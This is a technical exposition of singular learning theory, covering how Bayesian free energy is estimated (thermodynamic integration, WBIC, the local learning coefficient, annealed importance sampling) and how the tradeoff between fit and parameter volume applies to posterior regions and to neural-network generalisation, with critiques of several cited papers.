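Computing the free energy of a single dataset requires an integral over all parameter values. The simplest estimate averages the likelihood over draws from the prior, as Drton and Plummer did for mixtures with three parameters. But only a fraction of about $n^{-\lambda}$ of the draws fit $n$ data points well. In the earlier reduced-rank regression with three hidden units and 500 data points, $\lambda$ is 13.5, so roughly one draw in $10^{36}$ fits well. Physicists have the same difficulty with partition functions, so they measure averages of quantities such as energy or work and compute the free energy from those.

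### Thermodynamic integration

The average energy is the derivative of $-\log Z(\beta)$, and $Z(0)=1$ because the prior integrates to one. Integrating the derivative from 0 to 1 therefore gives

$$F_n=-\log Z(1)=\int_0^1\mathbb E_\beta[nL_n]\,d\beta .$$

For the ten coin tosses with seven heads, the average energy falls from 10 at $\beta=0$ to 6.55 at $\beta=1$. The trapezoid rule with eleven equally spaced values of $\beta$ gives a free energy of 7.21, close to the exact 7.19.

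The same grid fails on larger datasets. In the Gaussian example with 99 data points and the truth at zero, the expected energy relative to the truth drops from 49.5 at $\beta=0$ to 4.0 at $\beta=0.1$. The trapezoid rule estimates the integral as 3.37, but the correct value is 1.81. Because the average energy behaves like $\lambda/\beta$, the range from 0.01 to 0.1 contributes about as much as the range from 0.1 to 1. Almost two thirds of the integral comes from $\beta$ below 0.1. Eleven temperatures spaced as fifth powers, $\beta=(j/10)^5$, reduce the estimate to 1.97.

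The small-$\beta$ end is harder to measure in singular models because products of parameters have heavy tails. The slope of the average energy at $\beta=0$ is minus the energy's prior variance. Heavy tails make this variance large, so the curve is steepest where it is hardest to measure. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $L$ weights in turn, each with a standard normal prior, and the true value of their product is zero. Without noise, the energy is proportional to the product of the squared weights, and its prior variance is $3^L-1$ times its squared mean. Estimating the mean energy to within about 10% requires 200 prior draws for one weight and 5.9 million for ten.

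Watanabe describes a variant that avoids the error of the trapezoid rule. For any grid from $\beta_0=0$ to $\beta_J=1$,

$$F_n=-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log\mathbb E_{\beta_{j-1}}\!\left[e^{-(\beta_j-\beta_{j-1})nL_n}\right].$$

This is exact because each term is the log of a ratio of neighbouring partition functions. The averages still need accurate sampling at every temperature, and he calls the amount of computation huge.

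### WBIC: one temperature instead of many

The derivative of the average energy with respect to $\beta$ is minus the variance of the energy, so the average energy falls as $\beta$ rises, unless $L_n$ is constant. Its mean over the interval from 0 to 1 is the free energy $F_n$. The average energy therefore equals $F_n$ at exactly one inverse temperature $\beta^*$ between 0 and 1. For the coin, $\beta^*=0.33$.

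Finding $\beta^*$ exactly requires knowing $F_n$, but the large-sample formulas give an approximation. The average energy is about $nL_n(w_0)+\lambda/\beta$ and the free energy about $nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n$, so they agree when $\beta=1/\log n$. Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion is the average energy at that temperature:

$$\mathrm{WBIC}=\mathbb E_\beta[nL_n],\qquad \beta=\frac1{\log n}.$$

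WBIC needs samples at only one temperature and can be computed without knowing $\lambda$. For the coin, the inverse temperature is $1/\log 10=0.43$ and WBIC is 6.99, a little below the exact free energy of 7.19.

Watanabe tested WBIC on 100 datasets of 500 points each from the reduced-rank regression with true rank 3. The table gives the average WBIC after subtracting the loss of the true distribution. It also gives his estimates of $\lambda$ from the change in average energy between $\beta=1/\log n$ and $\beta=1.5/\log n$, with standard deviations in brackets.

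| Hidden units | $\lambda$ | Estimated $\lambda$ | WBIC | $\lambda(\log n-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.5 | 13.44 (0.47) | 71.1 | 70.4 |
| 4 | 15 | 14.69 (0.60) | 77.9 | 78.2 |
| 5 | 16 | 15.74 (0.66) | 83.3 | 83.4 |
| 6 | 17 | 16.53 (0.88) | 87.7 | 88.6 |

With one and two hidden units, WBIC was about 17,900 and 3,089, so minimizing WBIC gave the true rank on all 100 datasets. The last column comes from the earlier formula for the Gibbs training loss, $\lambda/\beta-\nu$, with $\nu$ close to $\lambda$ at high temperature. The agreement confirms the formula for the average energy, but it doesn't show how close WBIC is to the free energy, because Watanabe did not compute the free energy in this experiment.

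WBIC can be far from the free energy because it matches only the leading terms and barely depends on the width of the prior. In the Gaussian example, widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 100 raises the expected free energy from 1.81 to 6.40, but raises WBIC only from 1.70 to 1.80. WBIC is therefore a poor tool for comparing priors, or models whose priors differ greatly in width.

WBIC also misses the $\log\log n$ term when the multiplicity exceeds one. For the noise-free cross $K=a^2b^2$, it gives 2.46 instead of the exact 2.09 at a thousand data points, and 5.86 instead of 4.96 at a million.

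Some models, such as $\mathcal N(t^2,1)$ with the truth at $t=0$, add a random error of order $\sqrt{\log n}$. The mean $t^2$ cannot be negative, so the effects of noise on positive and negative means cannot cancel. They do cancel for regular models and reduced-rank regression.

### The local learning coefficient estimator

Solving the average-energy formula for $\lambda$ gives an estimator that Lau and colleagues apply around one trained solution $w^*$:

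$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\left(\mathbb E_\beta[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\right),\qquad\beta=\frac1{\log n}.$$

It measures how much the loss rises when random noise moves the weights away from $w^*$. (Furman and Lau print $1/\beta$ in place of the factor $\beta$. At 100,000 data points, anyone who used their formula as printed would get an answer about 133 times too large.)

For a large network, no sampler can explore the whole posterior, so Lau and colleagues add a spring that pulls the weights back towards $w^*$. They sample from a density proportional to

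$$\exp\!\left(-n\beta L_n(w)-\tfrac\gamma2\|w-w^*\|^2\right)$$

by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. At each step, the algorithm computes the loss $L_B$ on a small random batch of data and changes the weights by

$$\Delta w=\frac\epsilon2\left[-n\beta\nabla L_B(w)+\gamma(w^*-w)\right]+\sqrt\epsilon\,z,$$

where $z$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. With exact gradients and a very small step size $\epsilon$, the long-run distribution of $w$ would be the one above. Batches make each step cheap, but they add noise of their own and remove the guarantee.

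The estimate of $\lambda$ depends on the spring constant $\gamma$. The one-parameter loss $w^4$ has $\lambda=\tfrac14$. With 100,000 data points, perfect sampling gives an estimate of 0.249 when $\gamma=1$ and 0.021 when $\gamma=1000$. The stiffer spring keeps $w$ so close to zero that the estimate depends mostly on the spring.

A weak spring, by contrast, may not keep the average near $w^*$, because its Gaussian factor is positive everywhere. If $K=a^2b^4$ and $w^*$ is at $a=0$, $b=1$, the local learning coefficient is $\tfrac12$. But the line $b=0$ has a coefficient of $\tfrac14$, so with $\gamma$ fixed it eventually dominates the average as $n$ grows. Lau and colleagues conjecture that their estimator converges to the local value under suitable conditions on $\gamma$, and leave the conditions and the proof to future work. In practice, the estimate may stay local partly because the chain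 is too short to reach the other region.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on 545 random deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the true values. The networks had roughly a thousand to 100 million parameters. They ran chains of 10,000 to 50,000 steps and kept the last tenth of each. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across the range of sizes, including when $w^*$ was found by training.

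The test is easier than a real application in one respect, because its labels contained no noise. This removes the $\nu$ term from the average energy. With noisy labels, the estimate at the true parameter would average about $\lambda-\beta\nu$, which is about 9% too low at 100,000 data points if $\nu\approx\lambda$. Using the training minimum instead of the true parameter lowers $L_n(w^*)$, and in a regular model this cancels the bias.

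For nonlinear networks, Furman and Lau compared the batch method with a full-gradient sampler that accepts or rejects each step. On a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two methods agreed closely for datasets of 100 to 100,000 points, so using batches did little harm. As Furman and Lau acknowledge, the agreement doesn't show that either estimate is correct, because nobody knows the true coefficient for that network.

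They also multiplied the weights of one layer and divided those of the next by the same factor, which leaves the network's function unchanged. The estimate stayed the same as this factor varied over eight orders of magnitude. However, they used the known factor to set the sampler's step sizes by hand, and in an ordinary network the appropriate scaling is unknown.

**Failures.** Lau and colleagues list several ways in which the estimator goes wrong:

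- If the step size is too small or the chain too short, the loss is still rising when sampling ends, and the estimate is too low.
- If the step size is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the chain diverge.
- If the chain finds a region with lower loss than $w^*$, the estimate can be negative, although $\lambda$ never is.

They recommend a step size at which an accept-or-reject test would pass 90% to 95% of the steps. Their text then advises a larger step when acceptance is too low, which is backwards because low acceptance indicates numerical error. In their experiments on image classifiers, they removed negative and divergent runs by hand. They suggest comparing estimates between similar networks instead of relying on the absolute values.

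### Free energy from work

All the methods so far assume that the sampler reaches equilibrium at each temperature it uses. In 1997 Christopher Jarzynski proved an exact relation for processes that do not. Suppose an experimenter starts with a system in equilibrium at temperature $T$ and changes some external control, such as the position of a piston, at any speed. The work $W$ varies from one run to the next, but over many runs

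$$\mathbb E\!\left[e^{-W/T}\right]=e^{-\Delta F/T},$$

where $\Delta F$ is the difference between the equilibrium free energies at the two settings.

Annealed importance sampling, which Radford Neal developed for statistics, uses the same idea with the exponent $\beta$ as the control. Each run starts with a draw $w$ from the prior, then repeats two operations until $\beta$ reaches 1:

1. Raise the exponent from $\beta_{j-1}$ to $\beta_j$ with $w$ fixed, and add $(\beta_j-\beta_{j-1})nL_n(w)$ to the work.
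2. Move $w$ by a random step that leaves the tempered posterior at $\beta_j$ unchanged.

The average of $e^{-W}$ over runs is an unbiased estimate of the evidence $Z_n$. If each run is weighted by $e^{-W}$, then after the first increase in $\beta$ the weighted runs follow the tempered posterior at $\beta_1$, and their average weight is $Z(\beta_1)$. The random step preserves that distribution, even if it barely moves $w$. The same argument applies to every later increase.

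By Jensen's inequality, the average work is at least $F_n$. Physicists call the excess over $F_n$ the dissipated work. If the random steps reach equilibrium each time, the coin example gives the following values.

| Equal steps in $\beta$ | Average work | Dissipated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 2.81 |
| 2 | 8.45 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 7.38 | 0.20 |

When the dissipation is large, the average of $e^{-W}$ depends mostly on rare runs with unusually little work. A modest number of runs usually misses these, so the free energy estimate is too high.

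The learning coefficient determines how many temperatures are needed. In the range where the average energy is $\lambda/\beta$, multiplying $\beta$ by a factor $r$ takes average work $\lambda(r-1)$ and raises the free energy by $\lambda\log r$. Going from $1/n$ to 1 in $k$ steps, each multiplying $\beta$ by the same factor, therefore dissipates about $\lambda(\log n)^2/(2k)$. With 1,000 data points and $\lambda=\tfrac12$, keeping the dissipation near one unit takes 12 temperatures. The ten-layer linear network from earlier, with $\lambda=2{,}750$, would need about 66,000. Using half its parameter count in place of $\lambda$ would give 1.2 million. These figures ignore noise and assume equilibrium at each step.

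Running the schedule backwards from a posterior sample gives an average work of at most $F_n$, which is a lower bound on the free energy. For the coin, a single backward jump gives 6.55. An exact posterior sample is usually unavailable, but if the data are simulated from a parameter drawn from the prior, that parameter is one, as explained under the Nishimori conditions.

"Annealed" in the method's name refers to the gradual change in temperature. The dataset stays fixed, so the method does not involve the annealed average over datasets.

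### Model selection with limited training time

Ohzeki (in his paper of June 2026) wants a version of WBIC for learners that stop before equilibrium. His protocol has three parts:

1. Specify the training algorithm, its settings and the number of steps $T$, and consider the distribution $q_R(w)$ of the final weights over repeated runs.
2. Write this distribution as a smooth factor $\varphi_R(w)$ times $e^{-nL_R(w)}$, which defines an effective loss $L_R$.
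3. Raise $e^{-nL_R}$ to the power $\beta=1/\log n$ and average $nL_R$ under the resulting distribution.

The average is about $nL_{R,\min}+\lambda_R\log n$, where $L_{R,\min}$ is the lowest effective loss and $\lambda_R$ is the learning coefficient of $L_R$. Ohzeki proposes adding the description length of the model and algorithm, then choosing the combination with the smallest total within the computing budget. Two algorithms could then receive different scores on the same architecture, which is not possible with ordinary WBIC.

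The paper contains no experiments, and its derivation assumes that $L_R$ is analytic and behaves like an ordinary loss as $n$ grows. In a simple example, the assumption holds only if training time grows with the dataset. Suppose the loss is $w^2/2$, $w$ starts from a standard normal distribution, and training uses Ohzeki's noisy gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1. After $T$ steps, the initial spread has shrunk to $0.9^T$, regardless of the amount of data. If $T$ is fixed while $n$ grows, the final distribution stops narrowing, $L_R$ tends to zero, and there is no $\lambda_R\log n$ term. With a million data points, the initial spread takes about 66 steps to shrink to the equilibrium width of 0.001.

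The score is also not fully defined. The distribution of final weights determines $L_R$ only up to an additive constant and the choice of $\varphi_R$, so nothing in the definition ties $L_{R,\min}$ to the training loss that the algorithm reached. Comparing two models requires a rule for fixing the constant and $\varphi_R$. Running the algorithm at a higher temperature would not sample the distribution in the third part, because it would change $q_R$ itself. The paper gives no procedure that makes the calculation easy, although Ohzeki presents ease of calculation as the main benefit. Despite its thermodynamic title, the paper does not use work or Jarzynski's equality, which already gives the exact Bayesian free energy from runs of finite length.

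### Response functions and their peaks

Physicists also learn about a system by disturbing it slightly. Multiply a posterior density by $e^{hg(w)}$, where $g$ is any function of the parameters and $h$ is a small number, and normalise again. The average of another function $f$ is then a ratio of two integrals, and differentiating that ratio gives

$$\frac{d}{dh}\mathbb E[f]=\mathbb E[fg]-\mathbb E[f]\,\mathbb E[g]=\mathrm{Cov}(f,g).$$

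If $g$ is the total log-likelihood $\ell=-nL_n$, then changing $h$ amounts to changing $\beta$, and the result is the exact covariance identity that Plummer uses.

Plummer's experiments instead track the susceptibility of $f$, which he defines as $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta(f)$. This is the response to a disturbance proportional to $f$ itself, whereas the response to temperature is $\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(f,\ell)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of $f$ changes with $\beta$ at a rate no greater than the product of the standard deviations of $f$ and $\ell$. The average can therefore change quickly only if $f$ or $\ell$ fluctuates strongly, but strong fluctuations do not imply a quick change.

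He sampled three models by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo over several orders of magnitude in $\beta$:

- In a mixture with means $\pm\mu$, he followed the average of $|\mu|$ and found a peak in its susceptibility at an intermediate temperature.
- In reduced-rank regression, the second singular value of the fitted matrix fell towards zero as $\beta$ rose, with a peak in susceptibility near the fall.
- In a network with ten hidden units, he measured each unit's strength by the product of the sizes of its input and output weights. The effective number of active units declined as $\beta$ rose, again with a peak.

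Plummer describes this behaviour as "phase-transition-like" and suggests that competing configurations cause the peaks. A peak can arise without any competition. Consider the regular Gaussian mean with a standard normal prior and a sample mean of zero, and let $f=w^2$. The tempered posterior is a single bell curve at every temperature, but

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta(w^2)=\frac{2\beta}{(1+\beta n)^2},$$

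which peaks at $\beta=1/n$. The peak only marks the temperature at which the data begin to outweigh the prior. A real phase transition becomes sharper as the system grows, so the informative test would be to repeat the experiments at several sample sizes and see whether the peaks narrow. Plummer varies only the temperature.

His account of the mixture as spontaneous symmetry breaking is also doubtful. The likelihood is the same for $\mu$ and $-\mu$, so with a symmetric prior the exact posterior gives both signs equal probability at every temperature. A sampler may get stuck on one side, but that is a property of the sampler. The average of $|\mu|$ can show how far apart the two components are.

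Susceptibilities are more directly useful when the disturbance is a change in the data. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shifts a language model's data distribution slightly, for example towards computer code, and estimates how this changes the posterior average of a quantity attached to one component of the network. Here $g$ is proportional to the difference between the losses on the two kinds of text. In a transformer with about three million parameters, the pattern of responses separated attention heads that continue repeated sequences from heads that rely on common short phrases. The paper estimates the covariances with the same kind of local Langevin sampling as the local learning coefficient, so the size of a response is uncertain for the same reason, which is that the sampler may not have reached equilibrium.

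## The tradeoff between fit and volume within Bayesian learning

A posterior can cover several different solutions, some simple but inaccurate and others accurate but complicated. We can find how much of the posterior lies on each by defining a separate free energy for each region of parameter space.

### A free energy for each region

Divide the parameter space into regions that don't overlap. The evidence $Z_n$ is then a sum of integrals, one per region, and the local free energy of a region $A$ is

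$$F_n(A)=-\log\int_A\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}\,dw .$$

By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of $A$ is $e^{-F_n(A)}/Z_n$, so the posterior odds between two regions depend only on the difference of their free energies:

$$\frac{P(A\,|\,\text{data})}{P(B\,|\,\text{data})}=e^{F_n(B)-F_n(A)} .$$

This is exact at every sample size. For large $n$, Watanabe's formula applies to each region separately:

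$$F_n(A)=nL_n(w_A)+\lambda_A\log n-(m_A-1)\log\log n+O_p(1),$$

where $w_A$ is the parameter in $A$ with the lowest population loss, and $\lambda_A$ and $m_A$ are the coefficient and multiplicity of the region. The formula therefore ranks regions within one model just as it ranks separate models. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, call this internal model selection.

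The conditions for the formula now have to hold in each region. A simple region usually can't represent the true distribution, and its best parameters are usually singular. As explained earlier, Watanabe's condition on the log density ratio can fail when both are true. The condition still holds if, for example, dropping the redundant parameters leaves a regular model.

### When the balance tips

Suppose region $A$ is simpler than region $B$ but fits worse. $A$'s learning coefficient is 5 lower than $B$'s, and its loss is 0.01 higher per data point. If we keep only the first two terms of the formula, the log odds in favour of $A$ are $5\log n-0.01n$.

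| $n$ | $5\log n$ | $0.01n$ | Log odds for $A$ | Share of $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.0 | 1.0 | 22.0 | over 99.99% |
| 500 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 26.1 | over 99.99% |
| 2,000 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 | over 99.99% |
| 4,000 | 41.5 | 40.0 | 1.5 | 81% |
| 4,168 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 42.6 | 50.0 | $-7.4$ | 0.06% |

Bayesian learning favors $A$ until $n$ reaches about 4,170. With little data, the loss gap of 0.01 matters less than the much larger fraction of $A$'s parameters that come close to its best fit. Enough data will always reverse this preference, however simple $A$ is, because $\log n/n$ tends to zero. Even if the gap in $\lambda$ were 1,000 instead of 5, the reversal would happen at about $n=1.4$ million.

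The log odds for $A$ rise until $n=500$ and then fall. Each new data point multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two regions' forecasts assigned to it. By the $\lambda/n$ law, $B$'s larger coefficient adds about $5/n$ to its forecast's expected loss, which exceeds $A$'s 0.01 disadvantage in fit until $n=500$. From 500 to 4,170 data points, $B$ predicts the next point better on average, but most of the posterior is still on $A$ because $B$'s early forecasts were poor.

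For other gaps, the free energies cross where $n/\log n$ equals the gap in $\lambda$ divided by the gap in loss. For $n>1$, $n/\log n$ is at least $e\approx2.72$. If the ratio of the gaps is below $e$, the two-term formula gives no crossing, and the more accurate region has the lower free energy at every sample size.

Chen and colleagues derive exact coefficients for a small network that compresses six inputs, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. Each input has two weights, which we can plot as a point in the plane. At the solutions of interest, these points form a regular polygon. The pentagon leaves one input out, and the hexagon represents all six.

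| Solution | $\lambda$ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The hexagon fixes two weights and a bias that are free in the pentagon, and each of these three parameters adds ½ to $\lambda$. They define the negative log-likelihood as half the squared error, so the loss gap is 0.0103 and the crossing from the two-term formula is near $n=1{,}010$. (Using the full squared error would give about 445.) They sampled the posterior and report that the main transition predicted by the theory occurs.

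The posterior shifts gradually from one region to another, though they describe it as jumping. If these were the only two regions, the pentagon's share of the posterior would fall from 95% at 660 data points to 5% at 1,340.

The same tradeoff applies to the noisy Turing machines described earlier. Murfet and Troiani note that at small or moderate $n$, a program with a low enough learning coefficient can have more posterior mass than a correct one, even if it gives wrong answers on some inputs.

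### What the two-term formula leaves out

Near the crossing, the log odds fall by about 0.0088 per data point, so an omitted term of size one moves the crossing by more than 100 data points.

The constants depend on the prior mass of each region and on how steeply the loss rises around its best parameters. A constant of 5 in favour of $A$, equivalent to about 150 times as much prior mass, delays the crossing to about 4,730. The same constant in favour of $B$ brings it forward to 3,590. If $A$ has multiplicity 2 and $B$ has multiplicity 1, the $\log\log n$ term adds 2.1 to the log odds for $A$ and delays the crossing to about 4,410.

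Constants can also remove the crossing. The log odds for $A$ never exceed 26.1, so a constant above that in favour of $B$ puts $B$ ahead at every sample size. Suppose all 15 hidden units do the same thing in $A$, so that reordering them changes nothing, while in $B$ they all differ. Counting every reordering as part of $B$ multiplies its prior mass by $15!$, which adds 27.9 to the log odds for $B$.

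*DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks Obey Occam's Razor*, an informal tutorial on singular learning theory, unintentionally gives another example. It starts from a one-parameter loss with a quadratic minimum at $w=-1$, where $\lambda=1/2$, and a flatter, quartic minimum at $w=1$, where $\lambda=1/4$. It then raises the loss at $w=1$ by 0.1 and finds by numerical integration that the minimum with more posterior mass around it changes from $w=1$ to $w=-1$ near $n=17$. The tutorial attributes this change to the difference in $\lambda$, but the two-term formula gives no crossing with these values, because the difference in $\lambda$ divided by the difference in loss is $0.25/0.1=2.5$, which is below $e\approx2.72$.

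The change to the loss function also gives it a second derivative of about 1.5 at $w=1$, so both minima have $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and the crossing comes from the constant terms. The loss is approximately $22.8(w+1)^2$ near one minimum and $0.1+0.74(w-1)^2$ near the other, so the constants favour the wider minimum by $\tfrac12\log(22.8/0.74)\approx1.7$. Dividing this by the loss gap of 0.1 puts the crossing at about 17.

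Sampling noise is a larger source of uncertainty, because the posterior depends on the loss gap in the sample, not in the population. Let $D_i=\log p(X_i|w_B)-\log p(X_i|w_A)$ be the amount by which $w_B$ fits the $i$th data point better than $w_A$ does. The total gap $\sum_iD_i$ has mean $0.01n$. If each $D_i$ has a standard deviation of 0.1, the total has a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt n$, which is 6.5 at the crossing. The next table shows how often the sign of the log odds differs from the two-term prediction.

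| $n$ | Datasets that already favour $B$ | Datasets that still favour $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2,930 | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,490 | 16% | 84% |
| 4,170 | 50% | 50% |
| 4,960 | 84% | 16% |
| 5,830 | 97.5% | 2.5% |

So "near 4,170" means between about 2,900 and 5,800. At exactly 4,170, one of the two regions holds more than 95% of their combined posterior mass in about 65% of datasets.

A standard deviation of 0.1 is also slightly too low if $w_B$ reproduces the true distribution. When two distributions are close, the variance of the log-likelihood ratio is about twice the divergence, so the standard deviation here is about 0.14 and the range widens to roughly 2,500 to 6,700.

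The noise can change the final outcome only when the population losses are exactly equal, because otherwise their difference contributes a term of order $n$, which outgrows the noise of order $\sqrt n$. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, give the example of fitting a single sigmoid to a symmetric, flat-topped curve. A rising sigmoid and its falling mirror image fit equally well on average, but on any particular sample one fits better by an amount of order $\sqrt n$. They show that this adds a term of order $\sqrt n$ to the expected free energy, which eventually exceeds any $\lambda\log n$ term.

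With a gap of 5 in $\lambda$ and a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise overtakes $5\log n$ at about 420,000 data points. Far beyond that, each region holds nearly all the posterior in about half of datasets, whatever its $\lambda$. The usual rule that the lower-$\lambda$ region ends up with nearly all the posterior when two regions are equally accurate therefore holds only if the regions' best parameters give the *same* distribution, so that the loss difference is zero on every dataset, as it is for two correct programs.

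### Which parts of the physical picture carry over

In physics, the relative probability of two states also depends on their free energies, and cooling favours the state with lower energy over the one with higher entropy. With $n$ as the inverse temperature, increasing $n$ likewise favours the region with lower energy, because the energy gap, measured in units of temperature, grows in proportion to $n$, while the entropy gap grows only as $\log n$.

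In the simplest physical case, two energy wells have the same number of quadratic coordinates. Cooling then shrinks the accessible volume of both by the same factor, so the entropy gap between them stays constant. The favored well changes when the temperature equals the energy gap divided by the entropy gap. The tutorial's crossing at $n=17$ is of this kind. In a singular model, the wells can have different heat capacities, in which case the entropy gap keeps growing with the sample size.

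Transitions in bulk matter are sharp because both gaps are proportional to the number of particles. A model with a fixed number of parameters has no such factor. In the example with a crossing at 4,170, the share of $A$ falls from 95% to 5% over about 670 data points if we ignore noise. If both gaps were 100 times larger, the crossing would stay at the same sample size, but the fall would take only about 7 data points. The term "phase transition" is therefore more accurate when the gaps are large.

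When a new data point arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each parameter by the likelihood of that point, which changes the total weights of $A$ and $B$. No physical force drives the posterior from $A$ to $B$, and nothing travels between the regions. Since no barrier can delay this reweighting, an exact posterior can't get stuck in the wrong region, unlike a supercooled liquid, which stays liquid below its freezing point.

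A sampling algorithm does have dynamics. *The Generalization Phase Diagram*, an informal post, observes that in continuous time, gradient descent with Langevin noise is equivalent to gradient descent on a free energy that depends on the whole distribution of parameters. The distribution over many runs descends this free energy, while a single run follows the slope of the loss plus noise with no preferred direction. Where the loss is flat, a single run has no drift towards the larger region, although after enough time it is more likely to be there. Whether ordinary gradient training follows the Bayesian tradeoff is a separate question, which Levine calls central and open.

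### What it means to minimise free energy

The statement "the posterior minimises free energy" is exact if the minimum is over distributions. As shown earlier, the posterior minimises $\mathbb E_r[nL_n]+\mathrm{KL}(r,\text{prior})$ among all distributions $r$ over parameters, and the minimum is $F_n$. Variational methods minimise the same functional over a restricted family of distributions.

The free energy of a region $A$ is the minimum of the same functional over distributions confined to $A$. The minimiser is the posterior restricted to $A$ and renormalised. The full posterior gives each region probability proportional to $e^{-F_n(A)}$, so regions with higher free energy still keep some probability. Chen and colleagues approximate the total free energy by the smallest regional value. With $k$ regions, this approximation is too high by at most $\log k$, or 0.69 for two regions at the crossing,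 where their free energies are equal.

The region that minimises free energy is defined only relative to a fixed list of regions. Enlarging a region can only lower its free energy, so without a fixed list the minimiser is the whole parameter space. Cutting a region into two halves of equal posterior mass gives each half a free energy $\log 2$ higher than the original region's, although the posterior hasn't changed.

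A single parameter has a loss but no finite free energy. If the prior has a density, a single point has zero prior mass, so the integral that defines its free energy is zero, and minus the logarithm of zero is infinite. It is therefore a mistake to say that a trained network's weights minimise the free energy.

We can assign a parameter $w^*$ the free energy of a small ball around it, as Lau and colleagues do to motivate their local learning coefficient. If $w^*$ is a local minimum of the population loss, then for a fixed small radius and large $n$ the ball's free energy is $nL_n(w^*)+\lambda(w^*)\log n$ plus lower-order terms. The radius affects only those lower-order terms, so the exact size of the balls matters little when we compare two minima.

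This works for the leading terms, but the free energy still depends on the ball's radius, and it grows without limit as we shrink the ball at fixed $n$. Once the loss is nearly constant inside the ball, halving the radius adds $\log 2$ per parameter, or 693 for a network with 1,000 parameters. The $\lambda\log n$ term also appears only when $n$ is large enough for the loss to vary noticeably within the ball. For $K=w^2/2$ and a radius of 0.01, $n$ must be much larger than 20,000.

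A ball that is too large can include a more singular point, which lowers the ball's learning coefficient. A spring that is too weak causes the same problem in the local estimator.

The requirement that $w^*$ be a local minimum matters too, because training often stops before reaching one. Suppose the population loss still has a slope of 0.1 at $w^*$. Within a ball of radius 0.01, the lowest loss is then about 0.001 below the loss at the centre. With 100,000 data points, this lowers the ball's free energy by about 100, and doubling the radius doubles the effect. Because the radius changes the leading term, we can learn little about $w^*$ itself from the ball's free energy.

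At a local minimum $w^*$, $\lambda(w^*)$ is a property of the parameter itself, because its value is the same for every sufficiently small ball around $w^*$ if the ball is held fixed as $n$ goes to infinity. It describes how the free energy of those balls grows with the sample size. Two minima with the same $\lambda$ and the same loss can still have very different shares of the posterior around them.

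## Does the tradeoff explain why trained networks prefer simple solutions?

A common explanation of why neural networks generalise applies the free energy of regions to ordinary training. It has three steps:

1. Simple functions take up more of parameter space than complicated ones.
2. Training ends in a region with probability roughly proportional to the region's volume.
3. Trained networks therefore tend to be simple, and they predict well when the truth is simple too.

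For a Bayesian posterior, the second step is true by definition if all the regions fit the data equally well. Engineers instead train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly moves the weights downhill on the loss of a small random batch of data. The definition of SGD doesn't involve volume.

Large networks often fit their training data perfectly. Two networks with the same training loss have the same energy, so only entropy, and not a tradeoff between the two, can favour one network over the other. Energy matters only if the simple solution fits the data worse.

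"Volume" here means the total prior mass of the parameters that compute a function. The exponent $\lambda$ alone doesn't determine this mass. A small $\lambda$ also doesn't guarantee a simple function, as the earlier random lookup table example showed.

### Do simple functions have more volume?

The strongest theoretical support for the first step comes from *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026), which studies networks of ReLU units. These units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose that a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ closely reproduces the true function, and that the weights of a much larger network, of width $W$ and depth $D$, are drawn uniformly from all the settings that fit $n$ training points. Madhow and Wang prove that the larger network's error rate on new inputs is then at most of order $wdWD/n$, up to logarithmic factors.

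The proof places the small network inside the large one. In each layer, about $wW$ weights lead into the small network's neurons, and these must stay near particular values, mostly zero, so that the rest of the network doesn't interfere. The other weights, roughly $W^2$ per layer, can take almost any value. If each constrained weight can vary over a fraction $1/q$ of its range, the good settings fill at least about $q^{-wWD}$ of parameter space.

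A bad setting, meaning one with error rate above $t$, fits all $n$ points with probability at most $(1-t)^n\le e^{-tn}$, so on average the bad settings that fit the data fill at most $e^{-tn}$ of parameter space. Once $tn$ is well above $wWD\log q$, most of the settings that fit the data are good. Haussler and colleagues compared entropy with energy in much the same way for finite classes.

The bound is far too loose to explain the accuracy of real networks. Suppose a network of width 1,000 and depth 10 takes 784-pixel images as input and has about 10 million weights between $-1$ and 1. Suppose also that a network of width 10 and depth 3 is enough for the task, and that predictions must be within 0.01 of the truth. The formula then gives $\log q\approx93$, so the bound is uninformative until there are more than nine million data points, even with the theorem's leading constant set to one.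 A second theorem allows corrupted labels, but if a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is corrupted, the bound is of order $W\varepsilon$.

Extra width can also remove the advantage of simple solutions. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) studies the recovery of a low-rank matrix from incomplete measurements. Its experiments compare gradient descent with "guess and check", which draws two matrix factors at random until their product fits the measurements. The learner had 15 linear measurements of a rank-one $5\times5$ matrix, and both methods represented the matrix as a product of two factors with inner dimension $k$, the width.

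They prove that as $k$ grows, guess and check becomes no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. Each entry of the product is a sum of $k$ independent terms, so by the central limit theorem the 25 entries approach independent normal variables. Fitting 15 measurements then gives no information about the ten remaining directions. Gradient descent from small initial weights, however, recovered the matrix well at every width tested, in both this linear model and one with a tanh activation.

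The theorem holds the fitting tolerance fixed as $k$ grows, and they note that a smaller tolerance might make guess and check work. In the $5\times5$ case with normally distributed factors, shrinking the tolerance can't fully fix guess and check once $k$ is at least 10. The product matrix then has a bounded probability density, so the guesses stay spread out even as the tolerance goes to zero.

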